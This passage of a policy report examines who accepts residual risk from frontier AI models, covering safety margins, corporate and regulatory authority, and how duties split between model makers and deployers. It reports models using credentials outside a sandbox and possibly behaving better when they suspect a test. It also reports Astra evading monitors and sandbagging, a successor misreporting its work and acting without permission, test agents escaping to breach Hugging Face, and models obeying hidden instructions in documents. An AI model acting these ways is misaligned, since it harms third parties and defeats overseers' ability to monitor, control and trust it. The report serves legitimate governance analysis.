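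Good results also become harder to interpret. Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Some or all of that improvement may be real, but a model that suspects a test more often may also behave better in tests than elsewhere.

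Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can check it for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the answer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions designs that may perform better but make the reasoning harder to read. If such a model voices suspicion less often, it could be recognising fewer tests or only writing less about them.

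The small samples also limit what can be concluded. Even if all 16 participants in a scenario had worked separately and failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 17% under the rule for clean tests. The low feasibility scores are more reassuring than a count of failures because they suggest that nobody came close, but an attacker will look for cases that the testers missed.

Reports from real use help but are incomplete. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. This suggests that the hazard isn't only theoretical and that monitoring catches some cases, but it doesn't show how many monitoring misses.

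### The safety margin in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, deals with some of this uncertainty. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers must build a safety margin into their criteria for accepting risk. The margin has to allow for three kinds of error:

- The risk may change after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable.
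- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers didn't draw out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected because people get round them or switch them off.

Suppose a developer will accept a model only if at most 1% of serious attempts get past its safeguards, and testers find that 0.2% do. If skilled attackers might succeed three times as often as the testers, and the safeguards might let through twice as many attempts before the next review, the true figure could be 1.2%. The developer should therefore not accept the model until the tests show about 0.17% or less.

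This margin is only as good as the factors of three and two, which the developer has to justify. A margin is also hard to apply to a judgement expressed in words. The Code allows developers to describe a risk as "moderate", for example, which can't be divided by six. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave the margin out.

Anthropic uses "safety margin" in a narrower sense. It gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider margin against attempts to get round the model's cybersecurity safeguards, while the company works to reduce false alarms. This makes the safeguards more cautious, but one can't tell from it how much risk the company would accept.

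### Three views of acceptable risk

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think residual-risk analysis "is feasible" for the most advanced models. They criticise AI researchers for building safety cases around tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

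Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are one example. Developers can't completely remove the relevant knowledge from the training data, so they use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, they also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The feedback training has the side effect of making the model more inclined to flatter its users, which the risk owner may then accept.

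The example shows that a developer can record a chain of controls and the risk that remains after each one. But it doesn't estimate how often dangerous help would still get through, and the risk that the owner accepts at the end is flattery. The three researchers accept qualitative arguments and expect many numerical methods to struggle with these models. Their claim that the analysis is feasible therefore holds for documenting the remaining risk, but they haven't shown that anyone can measure it.

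Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit AI systems. A safety case is less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, and it can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. It may therefore create a false sense of safety. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft created one even though engineers had known the aircraft for 30 years.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both describe current methods as immature and recommend that developers consider more than the model's abilities. A developer could also narrow the claim in its safety case from "this model is safe," which is far too broad, to one that testers can try to disprove, such as "this version, with these safeguards, gives little extra help with known weapons to people without training."

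van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, ask what would make the remaining risk acceptable. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk of each hazard acceptable, but doesn't fully settle what that means. They wrote about robots that keep learning after release, but their three conditions also apply to the weapons hazard:

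- **Limited:** There must be credible limits to the harm, including how many people it could reach and whether anyone could reverse it. This is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody can promise that an epidemic would stay small.
- **Justified:** It matters who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. Here nearly everyone bears it, and few people have any say.
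- **Modifiable:** People must be able to revise the judgement. A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that others have downloaded, or advice that a user has already received.

Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability alone doesn't make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Applied strictly, this principle would also rule out nuclear power stations. It is more useful as a reason to look for ways to reduce both the probability of harm and its severity, which better detection of outbreaks could limit.

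### Can ALARP work without established good practice?

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite. They suggest using ALARP to address this, but if the harm is infinite, any control that reduces its probability at all has infinite value, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate. The developer has to put a finite value on the harm before ALARP can work.

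Suppose a developer is assessing the risk of an attack that would kill a million people, and values preventing each death at £2 million. A control that lowers the yearly probability of the attack by one in a million is then worth £2 million a year. But if the reduction could be anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, the control is worth between £200 million and £20,000 a year, and the developer could use that range to defend almost any decision.

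HSE's rule against counting costs that fall on other people also fits AI systems badly. When a classifier blocks harmless research, much of the loss falls on scientists and on the patients they might have helped. A strict ALARP calculation would therefore leave out one of the main arguments against very cautious safeguards. The benefit-risk judgement used for medical devices would account for it better.

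Other parts of ALARP don't need reliable probabilities. A developer can search systematically for further controls, adopt the cheap ones without calculation, and record why it rejected any others. Good practice can also start from a few examples. If one company successfully vets the people who get a version of its system with fewer biology safeguards, its competitors should have to explain why they don't do the same. But early good practice may only reflect what companies found convenient, so copying it isn't enough to show that a risk is ALARP.

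### The US Army's narrower problem

AI is easier to assess when the developer knows who will use it and what for. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel describes how the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command is adapting its methods to AI in mission software. The office uses *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which can find hazards that arise even when no component has failed.

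The analysts first ask what losses matter to the people involved, including aircrew and noncombatants. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the operation, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

Suppose an AI program warns helicopter pilots about obstacles at a landing site. It could fail to warn them, give a false warning that makes them steer into danger, warn them too late, or stop warning them too soon. The causes might include poor training data and a crew that has learned to ignore the program. The results go through the same eight steps used for other defence equipment, so an official still has to accept the remaining risk.

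Mutuel also wants to combine risks from the equipment with risks from how soldiers use it, and she wants the units that receive the software to monitor it. On one aviation project, the analysis revealed missing connections between systems and produced new test cases. Those results are useful, but they don't show that the method prevents accidents. Mutuel calls such methods "not a complete solution", and her office has only begun to update its software safety regulation for AI.

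The method would work less well for the weapons hazard. The Army can limit the landing program to certain aircraft, crews and missions, and it expects to field only systems whose decisions people can override. A general-purpose model has no single mission, and some of its users will try to make it cause harm.

### Accepting the risk without closing the entry

A developer could close the weapons entry if it showed that a model lacked the relevant knowledge and that users couldn't restore it with other tools or more training. This may be realistic for a small model that does one job. For a model that already has CB-1 capabilities, the developer would have to show that its safeguards will work against future attackers, which current tests can't show.

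The entry should therefore stay open, even if somebody accepts the risk for now. American defence programmes keep hazards open in this way when they accept an event risk for one prototype and one trial. An AI developer could accept the risk for one version of a model, with specified safeguards and users, for three months. The developer would record the results of attempts to get past the safeguards, the safety margin, and the range of uncertainty in the three figures behind the estimate. It would also list the changes that would end the acceptance early, such as a published way round the safeguards, a looser classifier or a new tool that makes the model more capable.

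## Who could hold the authority to accept risks from AI systems?

If an AI developer keeps the weapons entry open and accepts the risk for three months, somebody has to sign the acceptance. At present, it is usually one of the developer's executives.

### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the process in most detail. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. The decision has four steps:

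1. Staff report what the model can do. If it has crossed a threshold, they also report on its safeguards and the risk that would remain.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk.
4. A safety committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

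OpenAI's advisory group can't block a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI also doesn't send larger risks to more senior people, as the defence ladders do. The chief executive can delegate the acceptance of a Critical risk in the same way as a High one.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. It requires staff to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. A hazard log needs the same information to show when to reopen an entry.

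Other developers also keep the decision inside the company. Anthropic gives it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, Microsoft to executive officers or their delegates, and Google DeepMind to internal governance bodies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 75%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices already in use. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The paper also found it unclear who had the final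 decision or a veto, though OpenAI's framework is fairly explicit about this.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

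The argument for this change is that if one company stops and a less careful rival carries on, the world may be no safer. OpenAI has a similar clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Under both policies, a company's decision to accept a risk depends on what its competitors do, which its executives don't control.

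### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model's cyber abilities before deployment.

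On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Among the evidence on dangerous ability, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the computer underneath. The case for release rested mainly on four things:

- **Refusals:** Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.
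- **Staying within bounds:** Testers set very hard tasks that a model could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
- **Monitoring:** Separate programs check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop activity that looks unauthorised.
- **Limited access:** A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities first, followed by more people working on defence.

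The release began two days later. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra could underperform on an evaluation without being caught when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

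That is a fair point, but the finding weakens two of the four grounds, monitoring and good behaviour in tests, which is less convincing if a model can hide what it is doing. Somebody at OpenAI therefore accepted a specific residual risk. The company deserves credit for publishing it, but neither announcement included an estimate of how many attacks would still succeed.

OpenAI didn't name the person who accepted the risk. Under its framework, that person would have been the chief executive, Sam Altman, or somebody he designated. The advisory group could have recommended against release, and employees could have raised concerns through an internal procedure. The board's safety committee could have stopped the release. The outside evaluators could only have reported what they found.

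The criteria were also unfinished. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the company rated Astra Critical without doing this, and describes the safeguards as improvised. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Medical-device makers have to set their criteria first, but OpenAI gave up that protection for its most dangerous model so far.

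### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI refused to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

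Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off, because a model that keeps stopping to ask may also give up too easily. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain explained the decision publicly, but the news reports don't identify who made it. The same people could have objected as with GPT-6 Astra, but this time an objector would have wanted the release to go ahead.

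The case shows that a company can reject its own product, as OpenAI did the day before its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so when the risks fall on outsiders. A model that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a hazard, so customers would have objected too. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A harder test would be a model that served its customers perfectly and endangered only other people.

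### Five tests for an acceptance authority

Engineering practice suggests five things to look for in anybody who accepts a risk:

- **Knowledge:** They have read the evidence and can question it. The Nimrod's independent adviser supported the sign-off without having done so.
- **Power to stop:** They can halt the work if the risk turns out to be worse than expected.
- **Independence:** They don't gain from going ahead, as a programme manager judged on schedule does.
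- **Answerability:** They are named, and somebody can make them explain or punish them afterwards.
- **Standing:** They can speak for the people exposed, as a user representative does for pilots.

The table applies them to seven candidates. The entries are rough judgements, and several depend on the country or company.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Power to stop | Independence | Answerability | Standing |
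|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Good | Yes | Poor | Mainly to the board and investors | Poor |
| Board safety committee | Partial | Yes, at OpenAI | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Outside evaluator or auditor | Good, if given access | No | Partial | Weak | Poor |
| National regulator | Partial | If the law provides it | Good | To ministers and courts | Good, within one country |
| Legislature | Poor | Yes, but slowly | Fairly good | To voters | Good, within one country |
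| International body | Poor at first | Only if states agree | Fairly good | Weak | Widest |
| Affected public | Poor | No | Mixed | None | Best |

No candidate passes all five tests. The candidates who know most about a model tend to gain from releasing it, and the ones with the best claim to speak for the people at risk know least about it.

### Executives and boards

The best argument for giving this authority to the chief executive is that they have better information and can act faster. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's safety practices, the company now has a control room that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. No regulator could act that fast. A chief executive can also pay for a better safeguard instead of only demanding one.

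But executives gain from a release, and they know only what they are told. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain describes the earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. Within days, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

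Staff in effect accepted a risk to another company when they let the test continue. A model can do harm before anyone decides to release it, so AI developers need the American defence rule that somebody must accept a risk before a test exposes anyone to it.

The people who prepare the evidence matter too. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. The change might bring safety work closer to the engineers or leave nobody whose main job is to question them.

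A board committee is further from daily pressure. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that strengthened the board's safety committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an Associated Press interview republished by Fortune (2025) that the committee's concerns range from catastrophic risks to everyday harms from widely used systems.

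The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in a 2026 court case that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models were involved or what the committee was worried about.

Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee is strong enough. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Two recent additions to both boards run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

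OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has since announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. This helps because he has no vote on the company's board, so he is less exposed to its commercial interests. However, he also works for the US government's AI standards centre, which may have to assess OpenAI's models, so he could face a different conflict of interest.

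### Outside evaluators and auditors

An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules. Either can expose a problem that executives have missed or would prefer to ignore, but neither usually has the power to block a release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could watch training and internal testing, where the Hugging Face incident began, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before launch.

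The weakness is that evaluators depend on the company for access. Under its May 2026 framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside advice but does not have to. An evaluator who is too critical may not be invited back, and one who works at the company for years may come to see risks as the staff do.

AI companies could, without waiting for a law, adopt the European railway rule that a company must give written reasons for rejecting an assessor's conclusion. The rule would work better if someone other than the company chose the evaluator and guaranteed its access, and if the evaluator could report directly to the board and a regulator.

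### What governments can refuse

The law in late 2026 gives outsiders more power to inspect AI companies than to stop them:

| Law or agreement | What people outside the company can do | Can they refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demand information, test models, require safeguards, impose fines | No approval beforehand, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Read the company's published framework, receive incident reports, seek fines | No |
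| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Receive disclosures and incident reports, seek fines | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Audit, if the company arranges it | No |

The EU's powers are the strongest. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. By the time it has gathered evidence and ordered a withdrawal, people may have used the model for months or downloaded it.

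California law requires companies to keep commitments that they write themselves. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is little compared with the value of a major release. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has further reduced its legal exposure by writing a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law. The new framework, for example, largely covers models released to the public, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models that only employees use.

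The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban after negotiations with the governor. Six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls and an outside auditor. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

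Governments also have some informal influence. In June, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and coordinated the rollout with the US government, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). Such coordination might allow an official to delay a model. But without published criteria or a recorded decision, nobody can tell whether the government accepted the risk, and no one is accountable for accepting it.

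A regulator with the power to refuse could hold this authority. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable models and take licences away from companies that broke the rules. A regulator has no shares in the company and can apply one standard to every developer, which would also address a developer's worry about being the only one to pause.

A regulator may know too little to use the power to accept risks well. It would need specialists, whom AI companies pay far more than regulators do, and it would have to judge new versions that appear every few months. Without those specialists, it would either approve whatever the company showed it or delay harmless models as a precaution. Regulators could start with the few models that reach a level such as Critical, where a mistake would hurt the most people outside the company.

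A legislature is better suited to setting limits than to judging individual models. It could, for instance, bar companies from releasing a model above a certain level of danger without a regulator's consent. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Reporter.gr said that governments have an important role in setting strong standards for the whole industry. However, OpenAI's framework was out of date within 17 months, and laws are usually harder to change. A law should therefore specify who decides and how much risk is too much, and leave the tests to people who can update them.

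### International bodies and the public

An AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack could cross borders, so even a good national regulator would represent only some of the people exposed. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI systems might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An international authority could also stop companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules.

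The IAEA inspects nuclear material and publishes safety standards, but each country licenses its own nuclear power stations. An international AI body could probably begin with similar work, such as checking companies' evidence and sharing incident reports. Giving it a veto would require rival governments to let foreigners block domestic companies' products, which seems unlikely soon.

The people exposed to a risk have the strongest claim to decide whether to accept it, but nobody can ask billions of people for their approval. Van Lier and colleagues call this the challenge of authority selection, meaning the question of who may legitimately choose for everyone when not everyone can take part. The public isn't a neutral judge either, since many people would gain from a model that helps find new medicines.

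A panel chosen by lot could hold this authority. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot's behaviour. That exercise concerned values and gave participants no power over a release. A similar panel could still advise on how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit, but it would be poorly qualified to judge whether a classifier works.

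### One body to accept, another to veto

Since no candidate passes all five tests, it makes sense to divide the authority. NASA already does this. A programme manager there can't accept a risk to human safety unless an independent technical authority agrees. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which an executive accepts risks and a board committee can refuse them.

Suppose the executive and the committee would each wrongly approve 20% of unsafe models. If a model needs approval from both and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of unsafe models get through. But more safe models are delayed. If each wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, together they block 19%. And if the committee sees only the executive's slides, it will tend to make the same mistakes, so the share of unsafe models that gets through could rise back towards 20%. A veto is therefore much more useful if its holder has staff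 who can examine the evidence for themselves.

The veto also has to apply automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release. OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, but the committee can't refuse something it never hears about. Nobody should be able to go ahead with a model at the Critical level until the committee has recorded its answer, and silence should count as a refusal.

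A sensible division of this authority would depend on who could be hurt. An executive could accept risks that fall mainly on the company and its informed customers, although customers who build products on the model complicate this. The board committee could hold a veto over High models. For Critical models, whose risks fall largely on people who never agreed to them, a public regulator should hold a veto as well. The executive would still have to accept the risk first, under their own name, so that the regulator's permission didn't replace the company's judgement.

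It should be easier to stop work than to start it. If any one of these people can halt the work but all of them must agree to resume it, a mistaken halt only delays the work, and a danger that was missed gets another review. Under this rule, the responders who noticed suspicious activity on 27 June could have stopped OpenAI's test themselves, and someone more senior would have had to sign off before it resumed.

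## How can acceptance be divided between the maker of a general-purpose model and those who deploy it?

An executive who accepts the risks of a general-purpose model can't know everything that customers will do with it. Suppose a hospital in the EU buys a triage assistant for its emergency department. The assistant summarises each patient's records, combines the summary with the nurse's notes, and suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient. A small software firm built the assistant on a language model from a large AI company, the maker. Under EU law, the firm is the assistant's provider and the hospital is its deployer.

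The maker knows how the model performs in its own tests, but doesn't know that the model is now used to rank patients. The hospital knows its patients and nurses but can't examine the model. The firm has some of the maker's knowledge and some of the hospital's.

Dividing acceptance makes it easy to miss a hazard. The maker finds that one summary in 50 leaves out an important detail, and accepts this on the assumption that users will also read the original. Nobody using the firm's product does, because the firm assumes the maker has dealt with omissions. The hospital assumes the firm has tested everything. If one omission in 20 makes a patient look less urgent than they are, one patient in 1,000 gets the wrong rating. Nobody has accepted this risk, which affects 60 people a year in a department that sees 60,000 patients.

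### Giving each hazard to one party

One way to prevent this is to name a single party to accept each hazard, normally the one that can do most to reduce it, and to list what the others must supply:

| Hazard | Who accepts the remaining risk | What the others supply |
|---|---|---|
| Summary omits a symptom | Firm | Maker: how often this happens, and with which records |
| Text hidden in a referral letter changes the rating | Firm | Maker: results of tests with hidden instructions |
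| New version of the model rates patients differently | Firm | Maker: advance notice, and time on the old version |
| Nurses stop questioning the suggestions | Hospital | Firm: planted errors for measuring how many nurses catch |
| Service fails on a busy night | Hospital | Firm and maker: how often to expect it |
| Somebody uses the model to help make a weapon | Maker | Firm: a product that doesn't let staff ask the model other questions |

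The firm accepts the risk from omitted symptoms even though the fault is in the maker's model. The firm chose to rely on summaries that nobody checks, and it could add a check or use another model. The hospital must still decide whether the total risk is acceptable for its patients, since it knows how well its nurses perform without the assistant.

Some hazards arise only because a deployer connects several products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first vendor then releases an update that makes its system more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may get worse because their vendor validated them with the old scores.

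Every vendor may have followed the rules, and Schnurr presents the division of responsibility as an open question. The hospital should probably own this hazard because it connected the systems. To control it, the hospital needs contracts that require each vendor to announce any update that could change its system's results.

### Assumptions of use in car parts

Makers of car parts have a similar problem because they may design a brake sensor before they know which cars will contain it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. Its developer writes down *assumptions of use*, the conditions on which the safety work depends. The company that builds the part into a car must confirm that each assumption is true of that car. Railway suppliers pass on their application conditions in much the same way.

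Suppose the sensor's developer assumes that the car will react to a fault signal within 50 milliseconds, but the car's computer checks for the signal only every 100 milliseconds. The carmaker can make the computer check more often, ask for a different sensor, or show that the delay doesn't matter. It can't fit the sensor and simply rely on the developer's safety work.

A model maker could write a similar statement. For the triage firm, parts of it might look like this (the figures are invented):

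| Part of the statement | Example | What the firm must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact model, available unchanged for 18 months | It can retest and switch before then |
| Tested use | Summaries of adults' medical records, up to 20 pages | It excludes children and longer records, or tests them itself |
| Error rate | 2% of summaries omit an important detail | Its own risk estimate includes this figure |
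| Known failures | Sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a document | It screens letters from outside the hospital |
| Assumed control | A person compares each summary with the original | Somebody does |
| End of validity | Further training, new tools or a new version | It repeats the tests after any of these |

The firm couldn't confirm that somebody compares each summary with the original, so it would find the missing control before a patient was harmed.

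The comparison with car parts is limited because engineers can specify every signal a brake sensor may receive, whereas a language model accepts any text. The maker's statement can therefore cover only the uses the maker has tested, and the deploying firm has to treat all other uses as untested.

### What makers pass on today

Since August 2025, EU law has required makers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks, usage policies, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about training and testing data. A firm could have all of this without knowing how often the model omits a symptom.

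The European Commission's *Article 53* requires enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A firm could argue that this includes omissions. But the article also protects trade secrets and doesn't require an error rate for any particular use.

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use model documentation unevenly. They also found no standard way to list what an AI product depends on, or who is responsible where one company's part meets another's. They warn that this creates blind spots where the parts meet.

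The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores how much large developers publish about their models. The average score was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. The index covers only public information. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, but nobody seems to have measured what makers disclose privately.

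A company that builds on a model and doesn't get the information it is owed can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission treats complaints as confidential but doesn't accept anonymous ones, and a small firm may hesitate to report the company its product depends on. The channel is for firms that build AI systems, so a hospital that only uses one has to get its information from the firm that built it.

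### What the EU AI Act requires of the firm

The provider of a high-risk system, here the firm, has the duty to accept residual risk. Article 9(5) of the Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the firm's controls to leave a residual risk that is judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the whole system. The Act doesn't specify who in the firm makes that judgement.

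The firm must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It must also consider what knowledge and training to expect of the hospital's staff, and where they will use the assistant. So it can't assume that a nurse in a crowded emergency department has ten minutes to check each rating.

Article 9(3) limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the design of its system or through technical information. The firm might argue that omissions come from the maker's model and so fall outside its duty. That argument is weak if the firm can add a check or change models. It would be stronger if every model on the market had the same flaw. In that case, there might be nobody with a legal duty to judge whether the risk is acceptable for patients.

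### When a deployer becomes a provider

A hospital can take on a provider's duties without writing any software. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, it does so if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift job applications. Similarly, a hospital that licenses a chatbot for writing letters and turns it into a triage tool would become the tool's provider. When only the name changes, contracts can allocate the duties differently.

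Schnurr describes a harder case, in which staff rank job applicants themselves but use a general assistant to summarise and compare the applicants' CVs. It is unclear whether the employer becomes a provider. A nurse who asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's records raises the same question. Treating these employers as providers could make providers of thousands of organisations because of what a few employees do, but exempting them may leave nobody required to assess a use that affects patients. The rule fits agents even less well, since an agent could take on a high-risk task that nobody chose for it.

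When the hospital becomes the provider of the system, the company that sold the chatbot no longer holds that role but must help the hospital. Under amendments made in July 2026, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These are the main things the hospital would need to judge the risk itself.

However, the seller owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms could be enough to release it from sharing failure modes. The Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its AI components to agree in writing on information and technical access, with no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. It isn't clear how the two rules apply together when a customer ignores the ban.

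### What the makers of the largest models accept

Article 55 places further duties on makers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning models that could cause serious harm across the EU. The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

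The EU's Code of Practice adds an acceptance step for makers that sign it. They set criteria for each systemic risk, apply them with a safety margin, and judge both the individual risks and their total. They may proceed with development or release only if both are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again.

Every signatory to the EU's GPAI Code of Practice must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The list doesn't include errors such as omitting a patient's symptom. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that makers must also decide who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risks. A maker could therefore comply fully and still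 have nobody responsible for errors that harm a customer's patients.

The various duties also start years apart:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Makers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Providers of systems for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
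| Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

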